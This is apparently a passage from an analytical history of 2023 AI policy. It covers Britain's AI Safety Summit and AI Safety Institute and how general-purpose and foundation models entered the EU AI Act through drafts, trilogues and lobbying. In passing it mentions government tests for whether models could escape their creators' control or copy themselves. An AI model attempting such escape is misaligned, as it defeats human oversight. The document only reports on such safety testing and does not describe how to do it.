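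The decision to invite China fits the safety nonprofits' view of the problem, since a danger to all of humanity gives rivals a reason to cooperate. Clifford, who led the negotiations, later told ChinaTalk that Chinese and Western views on AI safety had a surprising amount in common. But a prime minister who just wanted a historic event would also have had reason to invite China. No account credits a nonprofit with the decision, and Sunak's team could easily have seen the advantages for themselves.

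The declaration had to be acceptable to both the United States and China, which may have helped the wording about catastrophic harm survive. Both governments wanted to avoid a disaster, and they could say so without committing to anything, whereas a promise to let foreign experts test their companies' models would have been a real commitment. The agreement on testing, announced the next day, did not include China.

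### The taskforce becomes an institute

Britain's most lasting contribution was the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak announced on 26 October. It made Hogarth's taskforce permanent in a new form, and its job was to test advanced models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or an ability to escape their creators' control. Until then, governments had to trust the companies' own tests. TIME put the institute's public funding at £100 million, about ten times the budget of the American institute founded at the same time. In 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute.

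Many of the institute's best-known staff came from the AI labs. Jade Leung left OpenAI in October 2023 to become its chief technology officer and took a large pay cut (Perrigo, 2024, *Jade Leung*). Geoffrey Irving, who had also worked at the labs, became chief scientist. The nonprofits were more prominent as advisers and partners. Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, worked with the taskforce before the summit. The institute's tests for loss of control continued that line of work, so this is one of the few cases where a safety nonprofit's idea can be traced into a British institution.

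The companies decided how much access the institute would get. Sunak told a London technology conference in June that they had promised "early or priority access" to their models, which went further than the White House commitments of July. But the British had agreed on the wording without settling what it meant. When officials asked for the models' weights, the labs' most valuable property, the labs refused. TIME reported that the officials gave up, admitted privately that they should never have asked, and concluded that keeping the labs friendly mattered more than getting the weights.

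The government worried that companies could watch its tests and adjust their models to pass, so the labs agreed not to keep logs of the tests on their servers. In return, the testers kept classified information out of the models and asked about harmless viruses as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The institute can look for dangers under this arrangement, but it can't certify that a model is safe or stop a company from releasing it.

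Britain gave the safety nonprofits a well-funded version of what they and the labs both wanted, but almost nothing that the labs opposed. Sunak was content with that. In November 2025 he told Olson (*ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, 2025) that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate" and that companies were working well with the testers in London.

### Whether the summit needed the extinction statement

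Sunak would probably have held an AI summit of some kind even if the Center for AI Safety had never published its statement. He liked the subject and needed an achievement. He had also claimed a leading international role for Britain on 24 May, and three lab chiefs had encouraged him to call a summit. How confident we can be depends on what happened at his meeting with them, and TIME's account contains evidence for and against this view. If Sunak invited the executives to a summit that day, he had decided to hold one before the statement came out. But if he also asked them why they had signed the statement, he already knew about it, and it could have influenced both his decision and the reference to "existential threats".

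The case that the statement affected the summit's timing is stronger. Sunak announced the summit eight days after the statement, when policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). His visit to Washington was a natural occasion for an announcement anyway, but without the panic he might have presented the summit as a vague proposal or saved it for later in the year. A long delay could have prevented the summit altogether, since Sunak lost office in July 2024, eight months after it took place.

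The summit's timing also affected other governments. A British official told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that the Americans had timed the announcement of their own safety institute to coincide with it. If the statement brought the summit forward, it may also have hastened decisions in Washington.

Safety nonprofits had their largest effect on the summit's content. A meeting about AI and growth, or about AI governance in general, like the G7's existing discussions, would have satisfied Sunak's political motives. The summit's focus on frontier models depended on people who had been thinking about loss of control for years, with Hogarth preparing for it and Bengio chosen to lead an international report on the science. Many of those people worked at labs, so the nonprofits share the credit. Without the nonprofits, the lab chiefs would still have had access to Sunak, but fewer ready-made tests to offer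 him and less public worry to cite.

Downing Street's papers could settle much of this. If a briefing for the 24 May meeting already proposed a summit, that would show that the published statement did not cause it. If a summit was first mentioned in a note written after 30 May, the statement would look much more important, especially if the note quoted it. The Center for AI Safety's records should show when Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed, and therefore whether Sunak could have asked them about the statement on 24 May.

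## How general-purpose models entered the EU AI Act

Unlike the British and American documents of 2023, the AI Act has a record of dated drafts. The drafts show when each rule on general-purpose AI appeared and how it changed, but not who asked for it.

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI by its intended purpose. Developers of a system meant for a high-risk purpose, such as sorting job applications, had to manage its risks and document how it worked, while most other systems faced few rules or none. This approach suits a tool with one purpose. The Future of Life Institute later gave the example of two image-recognition systems, one that finds skin cancer and one that finds potholes. A single system that can do both has two different purposes, and a large language model has too many to list. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, compared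 fitting such systems into the Act to putting a square peg in a round hole. The Commission had not tried to fit them in, and its proposal was "conspicuously devoid of references to general-purpose AI", according to Lee and Chaudhry in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

### From exclusion to obligations

The bill then went to the European Parliament and the Council. National governments take turns chairing the Council for six months each, and the government in the chair, called the presidency, writes the compromise drafts. Three presidencies dealt with general-purpose AI before Parliament settled its own position.

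| Date | Draft or event | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission's proposal | Nothing specific |
| 29 November 2021 | Slovenian presidency's draft | Selling or using such a system "should not trigger any of the requirements" |
| 13 May 2022 | French presidency's draft | Systems with possible high-risk uses "shall comply" with rules on risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and security |
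| Late September 2022 | Czech presidency's draft | Some high-risk rules apply, but the Commission decides later how |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| 6 December 2022 | Council's position | Same as the Czech draft |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's position | Developers of foundation models must assess "reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, rights, democracy and other interests |

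Slovenia added general-purpose AI to the bill to exempt it. Its draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), drew on written comments from eighteen governments. Under a new Article 52a, a company that used a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose would count as the system's provider and take on the provider's duties. For example, a small firm that built a hiring tool on OpenAI's GPT-3 would have been responsible for the whole system, and OpenAI would have had no duties.

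France reversed this less than six months later. Its draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022), applied most of the high-risk rules to any general-purpose system that people might use for high-risk purposes. It also required developers to give companies building on their systems the information those companies needed to comply. France said it wanted to share responsibility fairly among the companies involved.

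However, the French draft had large gaps. It exempted small and medium-sized companies and any developer that had "explicitly excluded any high-risk uses" in its instructions. The second exemption did not apply to developers with good reason to expect misuse, but developers would judge that for themselves. They would also check their own compliance, without an outside inspector.

The Czech presidency kept some high-risk requirements for general-purpose AI but put off the hardest part, which was deciding how they would apply. The Commission would do that in a later legal act, according to the European Commission's *Council of EU*. The employers' federation BusinessEurope still complained that regulating general-purpose AI so broadly contradicted the law's risk-based approach.

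### Before and after ChatGPT

ChatGPT can't be the reason general-purpose AI entered the Act, because OpenAI released it a year and a day after the date on the Slovenian draft. The Council adopted its position six days after the release, but the general-purpose rules had not changed since late September, according to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* accurately describes the position as coming "just after the launch of ChatGPT", but readers could wrongly infer that the launch shaped those rules.

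Earlier models had already made the subject hard to ignore. The Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU Can Take On General Purpose AI* called the question "hotly debated" and gave GPT-3 and image generators such as Stable Diffusion as examples. These systems impressed specialists and filled social media with pictures, but they caused far less alarm than there was in 2023, so public pressure explains little about the Council's drafts.

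ChatGPT partly explains Parliament's position on general-purpose AI. Members had been debating the subject since at least the summer of 2022, but by March 2023 Benifei and Tudorache, who were leading the work, had a new proposal to classify as high-risk any AI that writes complex texts without human oversight. This was obviously a response to ChatGPT. The pause letter appeared on 22 March, probably too late to have prompted the proposal.

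Parliament's final position also required developers of generative models to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. Neither the French draft nor the Future of Life Institute's 2022 amendments included this. Parliament wrote its requirements into the law instead of leaving them to the Commission, so its text was stricter than the Council's in that respect. Without ChatGPT, the final Act would probably have contained something like the Czech draft.

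### The Future of Life Institute's campaign

The Future of Life Institute opened a Brussels office in mid-2021, soon after the Commission published its proposal. It had a team of three, including Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat. Politico reported this in late 2022, according to a summary by the news site NEWS.am.

The institute had a tiny staff, but its lobbying budget is hard to compare with the technology industry's, which Corporate Europe Observatory put at €113 million a year across all subjects. The institute is in the EU's Transparency Register, which since September 2021 has not required non-commercial organisations to declare their lobbying spending.

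The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* came out on 4 August 2021, almost four months before the Slovenian draft. That year the institute also warned in *Wired* that leaving general systems out would let "increasingly transformative technologies" escape scrutiny. The warning did not persuade the Slovenian government.

Not everyone who shared the institute's worries agreed with its aim. *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a discussion on an effective altruist website, records their reactions to the Slovenian exemption. One commenter leaned in favour of it, reasoning that no regulation was better than "inappropriate regulation". Another called it a double-edged sword because a separate article on general-purpose AI could later hold rules written just for such systems, which is roughly what happened.

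The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), published in March, included replacement articles for the Act. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) repeated them in May and mentioned that France was considering moving general-purpose AI to a new Article 4a. The institute was evidently following the Council's work closely, and may have been in touch with French officials.

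After France published its draft, the institute's newsletter ran the headline "France backs major FLI position" (Jones (2022), in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*). The headline presents France as agreeing with the institute, but doesn't credit the institute with writing the draft. The newsletter mentions two activities from that spring, but neither is likely to have influenced the French. One was a workshop for assistants in the European Parliament, which had no part in writing the Council's draft. The other was an article in Euractiv on 30 May, more than two weeks after the date on the draft. The March amendments came early enough to have had an effect, but nobody has shown that French officials used them.

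The institute's May paper warns about GPT-3's anti-Muslim bias, leaks of personal data and a chatbot that told someone to commit suicide. It also argues that small European companies would bear the cost of making other companies' systems comply. The paper doesn't mention extinction, and the institute did not campaign on it. Politico noticed that the group played on European fears of American and Chinese dominance. These arguments were probably good lobbying, but many others were making them too, which makes the institute's influence harder to isolate.

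### Who was winning in 2022

Politico concluded that the institute had influenced some of the most contested parts of the Act and that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German centre-right MEP Axel Voss, said its staff were "rather pragmatic" and had "legal and technical expertise", but thought they were sometimes too worried about technology. Zenner did not need to impress donors, so his opinion is better evidence than the institute's newsletter. But Voss had already suggested a rule of this kind, so Zenner may have found the institute persuasive because it agreed with his employer.

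A few months later, in its February 2023 report on the technology companies' "lobby blitz", Corporate Europe Observatory said the companies had got what they wanted. Both accounts covered the period in which the Council settled its position, but they differed on which side had won.

The disagreement is largely about which earlier draft to compare the Council's position with. It was a clear gain for the institute over the Slovenian draft, because general-purpose AI was now in the Act, but it was also a gain for the companies over the French draft, because the duties would not apply until the Commission had worked out the details.

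### The institute's amendments and the adopted wording

The institute's proposals match the drafts in general direction but much less in detail. The table compares the institute's 2022 amendments with the two positions that went into the final negotiations.

| What the institute asked for | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI covered by default | Yes, if it might have high-risk uses; details later | Yes, for foundation models |
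| An outside body checks each system before release | No, developers check their own | References to independent experts, but no outside certification |
| Developers assess foreseeable misuse | Partly | Developers assess "reasonably foreseeable risks" |
| The original developer stays responsible | Not if it rules out high-risk uses | Yes, for foundation models |

The second row was probably the most important to the institute, but it got little of what it wanted there. In July 2023 it was still asking for outside assessment. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) also urged negotiators that month to delete the exemption for developers that rule out high-risk uses, calling the exemption a loophole.

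The institute defined a general-purpose system as one "able to perform generally applicable functions such as image/speech recognition", followed by a list that included question answering and translation. The French definition contains nearly the same list. Both took it from the recital that accompanied the Slovenian exemption, quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), so this shared wording is not evidence of influence.

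France also changed the definition in a way the institute would not have wanted. The Slovenian and institute versions defined a system by what it was "able" to do. The French version defined it by what its provider "intended" it to do, and a developer has more control over its stated intentions than over its model's abilities.

The institute and France also both numbered their proposed articles 4a, 4b and 4c, but anyone inserting three articles after Article 4 would have done the same. The institute's Article 4b required an outside assessment, while France's let developers assess themselves. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" is no better a clue, since the institute pointed out that product safety law commonly uses the idea.

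In June 2023 Parliament defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale" and adaptable to many "distinctive tasks", according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*. The definition came mostly from a paper by Stanford University researchers. Brakel and Uuk objected to the data requirement because a developer might instead train a general model in a simulated environment. They also wanted the phrase "distinct tasks" and called "distinct" crucial.

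The institute got both changes. The adopted definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*, mentions large amounts of data only as one possibility and refers to "distinct tasks". The second change came very late. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a draft of 28 November, still had "distinctive", while the *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023) of early December has "distinct".

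Still, a careful editor would have replaced "distinctive" with "distinct" without any lobbying, because "distinctive" was the wrong word. The data change matters more because it determines which models the law covers. It may well have come from the institute, but the Council's presidency said it wanted a "technology-neutral" approach, which would lead to the same edit. Both matches are therefore weak evidence of the institute's influence, the kind Collier calls "straws in the wind."

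### Other people who noticed the gap

In its papers, the institute names two others who had similar ideas. Voss had proposed a version of the institute's definition in a draft opinion for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI, had argued that exempting general-purpose systems would leave the companies that used them with duties they might be unable to meet. These acknowledgements are fairly believable because they weaken the institute's own claim to credit.

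Officials had good reasons of their own to reject the Slovenian exemption. A company that buys access to a model can't inspect the training data, and most of the buyers Europeans cared about were European, while most developers were American. Many governments commented on Article 52a, and several parliamentary committees proposed changes or alternatives. In its November 2023 note, the Council of the EU said that both its own rules and Parliament's aimed to distribute responsibilities more fairly.

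Another nonprofit, The Future Society, which works on AI governance, had registered as an EU lobbyist in September 2018, nearly three years before the institute opened its Brussels office. According to LobbyFacts' page *The Future Society*, which republishes data from the EU register, four people did the group's EU work in 2023, equivalent to two full-time staff. The group was not entirely separate from the institute, which gave it €365,000 that year, about 18% of the group's budget. Its listed meetings with senior Commission staff about the AI Act began only in October 2023. The list leaves out meetings with junior officials, so the group may have had some earlier influence that the register doesn't show.

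Other nonprofits were wary of the Council's rules. Creative Commons' *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position, Questions Remain on GPAI* (2022) argued that open-source developers should share information with the people who use their software but should not be responsible for what those people do with it.

Support for some kind of AI regulation was also common. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) analysed responses to public consultations on European AI rules. It found that every type of non-state group had concerns about AI and supported some regulation, though businesses were less worried and wanted laxer rules than the others. The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. An outcome that pleased the Future of Life Institute was therefore likely to please many other groups.

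General-purpose AI would very probably have entered the Act without the institute. Slovenia had already raised the subject, and the objections to its exemption were easy to see. It is less certain that France would have reversed the exemption as quickly or completely. A few capable people working on a neglected article for a year can make a difference when most lobbyists are busy with other parts of a long bill. But Voss and ALLAI had made similar proposals by March 2022, so the institute was at most one of several groups pushing in this direction.

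### OpenAI and the high-risk label

OpenAI wanted to keep its models out of the high-risk category, and three of its representatives told Commission officials so at a meeting in June 2022. In September the company sent officials at the Commission and the Council a white paper arguing that GPT-3 "is not a high-risk system" by itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. TIME obtained the documents, and Weatherbed summarised TIME's findings in *OpenAI lobbied the EU to avoid harsher AI regulations*.

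The outcome was close to what OpenAI had asked for. Parliament dropped the March proposal to treat text generators as high-risk and created a separate category for foundation models, with lighter duties. OpenAI told TIME that it supported the new category.

Members of Parliament reported 67 meetings on AI in March 2023, the most of any month that year up to early October. Four were with OpenAI. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, recalled that OpenAI had demonstrated ChatGPT to her and called for "flexibility". Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the companies' lobbying appears to have worked.

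But Google and Microsoft made the same argument as OpenAI, with far more lobbyists. Voss, who had wanted general-purpose AI in the Act, said the March proposal would make many activities high-risk "that are not risky at all". He led no committee on the bill's final text, but Parliament needed votes from the centre-right, whose members could easily have blocked the proposal without hearing from OpenAI. OpenAI probably reduced its chance of defeat, though nobody can say by how much.

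OpenAI didn't get everything it wanted. Altman said in spring 2023 that the company would leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the threat. A Stanford study found that developers mostly fell short of Parliament's proposed requirements, especially on disclosing copyrighted material and energy use. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told TIME that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused when officials offered to make them a legal minimum.

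### The AI Now brief

In April 2023 a group of researchers who worked mostly on present harms also published a brief asking the EU to keep general-purpose AI in the Act. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute led the brief with Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and three others. More than 50 organisations and individuals signed it.

The brief argued that models had already caused harm, partly because of developers' choices about data and design that a company using the finished model could not correct. These reasons had little to do with losing control of AI. The brief said developers should therefore be accountable from the start and should not be able to avoid responsibility with "a standard legal disclaimer". It also warned against rules aimed narrowly at chatbots.

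On the law itself, this was very close to the Future of Life Institute's position. Both groups wanted duties for the original developer, opposed the exemption for developers that rule out high-risk uses, and preferred the Council's broad category to a narrower one. *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022), the institute's Euractiv article of May 2022, was an earlier example of such co-operation, with a co-author from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties.

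The Council had agreed to cover general-purpose AI months before the brief came out, so the brief can't be the reason the Act covered it. The brief could have helped keep such models in Parliament's text, which members were still negotiating. Without the safety nonprofits in 2023, members would still have had a detailed case for regulating developers, from people with better ties to European rights groups than the nonprofits had.

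Parliament's list of risks covered health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. These are closer to AI Now's concerns than to the extinction statement's. In July, Benifei said the law looked past "existential risks" to the role of technology in everyday life (Vanham, 2023, *EU's new A.I. regulation looks past 'existential risks'*).

Neither camp was fully satisfied with the new category of foundation models. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights said that Parliament's position was "much less broad" than its earlier work on general-purpose systems. Brakel and Uuk feared that companies would avoid the duties by selling a model only as a finished product that nobody could build on. They gave Anthropic's Claude as an example of a leading system that might not count as a foundation model.

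## How the EU's foundation-model rules survived the final negotiations

Safety nonprofits and present-harms groups had both found Parliament's rules for foundation models too weak, and in November 2023 they nearly lost even those. Parliament, the Council and the Commission were by then negotiating the final text of the AI Act in trilogues, which are closed and leave little public record. Leaked drafts and interviews show fairly well what the negotiators offered each other from week to week, but it is much harder to find out why they changed their minds.

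### Eight weeks of bargaining

Spain held the Council's presidency in the second half of 2023. By mid-October the Council was considering tiered rules, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. All foundation-model developers would have some duties, and those with "very capable" models would also have to reduce risks and might face regular outside audits. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, estimated that about ten companies would fall into the top tier. A deal seemed close, and Tudorache spoke of only three remaining stumbling blocks in *EU AI Act nearing agreement despite three key roadblocks* (Fleming-Jones, 2023), published on 23 October.

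At a Council working group meeting on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy objected to any binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss (Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk*, 2023). Kai Zenner, Axel Voss's adviser, dated the walkout to Friday 10 November and said that on that day he would have given the Act "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing (IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*). By the following Wednesday, his estimate was back to 50%.

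The three governments circulated a joint paper on 18 November, which Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* summarises. They argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology. They proposed that developers follow a code of conduct in line with G7 principles and publish technical sheets with each model's intended uses and the results of bias studies. A company would face penalties only if it broke the code repeatedly.

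The objection was serious because the Council has to approve the law. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half of the EU's population, and Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) foresaw no qualified majority without them. *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (Genna, 2024) explains that four governments can be enough to block a law. Three cannot, so France, Germany and Italy needed at least one ally. Fortune (2023) reported that other EU countries had joined Parliament in pushing for rules on foundation models.

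The Commission then tried to save the tiers with a compromise on 20 November. The compromise kept binding duties but set the threshold for the top tier at 10^26 operations. It also borrowed the technical sheets from the three governments' paper. The best source on it is *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University.

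The talks were still stuck a week later. At a meeting on 27 November, the Spanish presidency refused to go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Parliament's negotiators said they could accept a code if the law also put basic duties on all developers, with binding rules on testing, evaluation and cybersecurity for models that posed systemic risks. The deal reached ten days later closely resembles this offer, so the Council probably moved further than Parliament in those last days. The member states' ambassadors were due to discuss a new mandate for the presidency on 1 December, but it remains unclear what persuaded them to move.

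### What Parliament kept and what it gave up

The December deal imposed some duties on every developer of a general-purpose model and additional ones on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

| Subject | Parliament, June | France, Germany and Italy, November | Deal, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding duties | Code of conduct, with penalties only after repeated breaches | Binding duties, with codes to help companies comply |
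| Information about models | Extensive documentation; a summary of copyrighted training material for generative models | Technical sheets | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training material |
| Assessing and reducing risks | All foundation models | No binding duty | Only models with systemic risk |
| Extra duties for the most powerful models | No separate tier | No separate tier | Evaluation, adversarial tests, incident reports and cybersecurity |

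Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) focused on the losses. The final deal dropped the checks on fundamental rights that Parliament had wanted for foundation models in general. According to Wang, it also dropped compulsory outside audits. Developers of open-source models, which anyone may download and change, were exempt from the documentation duties unless their models posed systemic risks. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), the legal scholar Philipp Hacker congratulated lawmakers who "stayed strong" but criticised how the deal treated foundation models and open source.

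The deal is much weaker than Parliament's June text but much stronger than the three governments' paper. If the talks had failed, the Act would probably have had to wait until after the June 2024 European elections, and a new Parliament might have wanted something else.

The codes of practice in the final Act apparently come from that paper, since neither the Council nor Parliament had asked for them in their earlier positions. The paper wanted codes to replace the law, but under the Act they give companies a way to show that they are obeying it until European standards exist. The codes also gave lobbyists another chance to influence the rules. In April 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported Corporate Europe Observatory's charge that large technology companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the first code.

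### Where 10^25 came from

Wang reports that in a position paper dated 13 October 2023, Microsoft called for the law to use a training-compute threshold to separate "advanced" foundation models from ordinary ones. The tiered plan became public only four days later, which Corporate Europe Observatory took as a sign that Microsoft had inside information. If so, Microsoft may have been responding to the negotiators' plan rather than inspiring it. Google opposed the new tier altogether.

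Biden's order of 30 October set a threshold of 10^26 operations. The Commission's compromise used the same number three weeks later, and Commission officials very probably knew about the American threshold. The researchers from nonprofits and labs who had suggested 10^26 in July may therefore have influenced the European draft through Biden's order. Some of them worked at Microsoft and could also have influenced it through the company's paper.

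Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 in December mattered a good deal, because the higher threshold would have left the top tier empty. Corporate Europe Observatory said that only GPT-4 exceeded the lower one, while European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *AI Act* estimated that it covered three American companies. At a press conference after the deal, the Commission said it had chosen the threshold to include important generative models, but it left companies to determine whether their own models qualified (Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*). None of these sources identifies who asked for the change. Parliament's negotiators had the clearest reason to want it, because they were trying to regulate existing models.

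Jack Clark of Anthropic thought that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024), he pointed out that very few American companies had spent $100 million on training one model, while many companies had spent more than $10 million. He guessed that the French start-up Mistral was one of them. Clark's own company had to obey the rules, but his prediction was sound. By late 2026 the duties applied, and the Commission's procedures for fining developers had been in force since 10 August (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). But experts and governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which tens of models were about to pass (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

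### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

Luca Bertuzzi covered the talks for the news site Euractiv. In *Europe Advances Its AI Act* (Hendrix, 2023), he said that large technology companies had such a bad reputation in Brussels that their opposition to a proposal tended to unite politicians against them. He considered national governments the bigger lobbyists, so a company that could shape a government's position, as he thought Mistral had done in France, had "the most powerful lobbying you can have".

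Mistral was founded only in April 2023 and had 22 employees. By July its representatives had met the head of the Commission's digital department, and the company was invited to dinner with President Emmanuel Macron. Stanislas Polu, whose start-up Dust was invited too, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha, a German developer, and ministers or state secretaries from June to November, including one with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. The company argued that the law should regulate uses of AI instead of models, and the German government took the same position in November.

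Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until May 2022. In office he had said that "we need more regulation" and accepted that Europe's rules might differ from America's. At Mistral he became one of the Act's best-known opponents and helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies criticized Parliament's text. He also sat on a government advisory committee on AI with Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying his former colleagues in government.

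France's change of position is probably the best evidence that Mistral mattered. The French presidency wrote the Council's strictest draft on general-purpose AI in May 2022, when O was still a minister and Mistral did not exist. Eighteen months later France was leading the opposition to binding rules. But a government that wanted a national champion could have worked out for itself what Mistral would prefer. In Germany, before any of the 12 meetings with Aleph Alpha, an economy ministry memo of April 2023 recommended that the ministry make itself "visible" on AI.

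Both companies were pleased with the result. Mensch called the Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, said a lot of work had led to "significant improvements on the finish line". Most of the demanding duties fell on larger American competitors, but the two companies did not get codes of conduct instead of a law. Two months after the deal, Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. Some Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying, though the investment alone does not prove that it had.

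Wang makes the most detailed case that the start-ups were decisive. The thesis uses process tracing, drawing on companies' position papers and records of their meetings with the Commission. American companies lobbied hard from December 2022 to June 2023, but Parliament's text still became stricter. The start-ups began lobbying in earnest in June, and by December the rules were weaker. Wang attributes their success to their privileged access to their own governments and to officials' greater trust in their technical information. Wang rejects a third explanation, that their tactics or arguments were different, because companies of every size warned about European competitiveness.

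The supervisor gave the thesis 95 out of 100 and praised its research, but it is undergraduate work and has not had the scrutiny of a journal article. The sequence of events supports Wang's conclusion but doesn't rule out others. Parliament would have had to make concessions to the Council in the autumn regardless of who was lobbying. Wang also assumes in all three proposed reasons that the start-ups made a difference, and so doesn't test whether France and Germany would have acted the same way without them to protect their industries.

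Like the start-ups, American companies lobbied the national governments, although Wang found few records of them doing so directly. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states during the trilogues, and Meta sent a 134-page document with new wording for dozens of articles.

In an earlier process-tracing study, which Wang reviews, Francesca Palmiotto tracked how the Act's drafts protected fundamental rights. Palmiotto concluded that the final version protected them less well than people had expected.

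### What the meeting counts leave out

Corporate Europe Observatory's most quoted figure is that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. The group had earlier put the share at 86%, and repeated that figure in *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023). The earlier figure was based on 97 meetings, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. The group did not explain the fall to 78%. Either another 30 meetings by the end of the year, half of them with companies, or a change in how the group classified meetings would account for it.

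Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners and their staff, only two fewer than all civil society organisations together. But meeting counts are a poor guide to who won. Commission officials mostly met companies, yet the Commission proposed the compromise that kept binding rules. Industry had about two thirds of the AI meetings that members of Parliament reported, but Parliament wanted the strictest rules. The counts also leave out meetings with national governments, such as Aleph Alpha's 12 in Berlin, which may have mattered more than dozens in Brussels. And they can't be used to measure safety nonprofits' access, because "civil society" combines them with every consumer and human rights group.

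### Who defeated the exemption

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, says in *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* that it "defeated" the exemption in November and December 2023. It also makes the more plausible claim that its campaign drew media and public attention to the attempt to exempt these models.

The campaign took place at the right time to have an effect, but ControlAI does not name a negotiator who changed position or a meeting where anyone did. The campaign also cannot have given Parliament the idea of regulating foundation models, which was already five months old. It could have been decisive only by changing the governments' position or stopping Parliament from giving in.

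Parliament considered a retreat. On 15 November Brando Benifei said that negotiators might break the deadlock by taking foundation models out of the text and leaving them to a future EU body, although he did not want that (Agence Europe). Support from outside could have helped him hold out. After the deal he credited "the resilience of the European Parliament". Carme Artigas, who negotiated for the Spanish presidency, called the deal a "historical achievement". Neither mentioned campaigners in these statements, but politicians seldom share credit on such occasions.

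Parliament could also trade concessions on other issues for rules on foundation models. Tudorache told IAPP that the dispute over foundation models was "interlinked" with those over facial recognition by police and over enforcement. In the final talks, Parliament first got most of what it wanted on models. Agence Europe reported that the Council then had the upper hand on policing and national security. France in particular wanted a broad exemption for national security. Negotiators may well have made such a trade, and a campaign about foundation models would have had little to do with it.

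The Commission had reasons to save the tiers whatever its officials thought about catastrophic risk. Genna notes that the tiers gave it new power, since it alone decides which models pose systemic risks, and he expects this to give it enough discretion to conduct industrial policy. It also had a precedent to follow. Genna thinks it probably borrowed the tiers from the Digital Services Act, an EU law that puts stricter duties on very large online platforms.

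Some European businesses wanted the rules too. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents more than 45,000 small and medium-sized firms, warned that self-regulation would shift responsibility for compliance to companies that built products on the models. It wanted outside assessment of the largest models, according to Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes*. It repeated its case before the last round of talks in *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*. This objection was awkward for the three governments, which said they were protecting European industry. Not all smaller firms agreed with the Alliance. Martin Ragan, a co-founder of the start-up Cequence.io, told DW that he leaned towards the three governments because he feared that reporting duties would put European companies at a disadvantage.

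Others appealed to the three governments directly. On 27 November Amnesty International's secretary general urged all three not to give in to the technology industry. The next day AI experts sent the German government a letter warning that a weakened or failed Act would be "a historic failure", as Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) reported. Daniel Privitera, who runs the Center for AI Risks and Impacts, a German safety nonprofit, sounded less as if he was warning of catastrophe. He argued in *AI Act* (Visser, 2023) that Europe would suffer if it let American developers write their own rules, and that strict duties should apply only to the strongest models.

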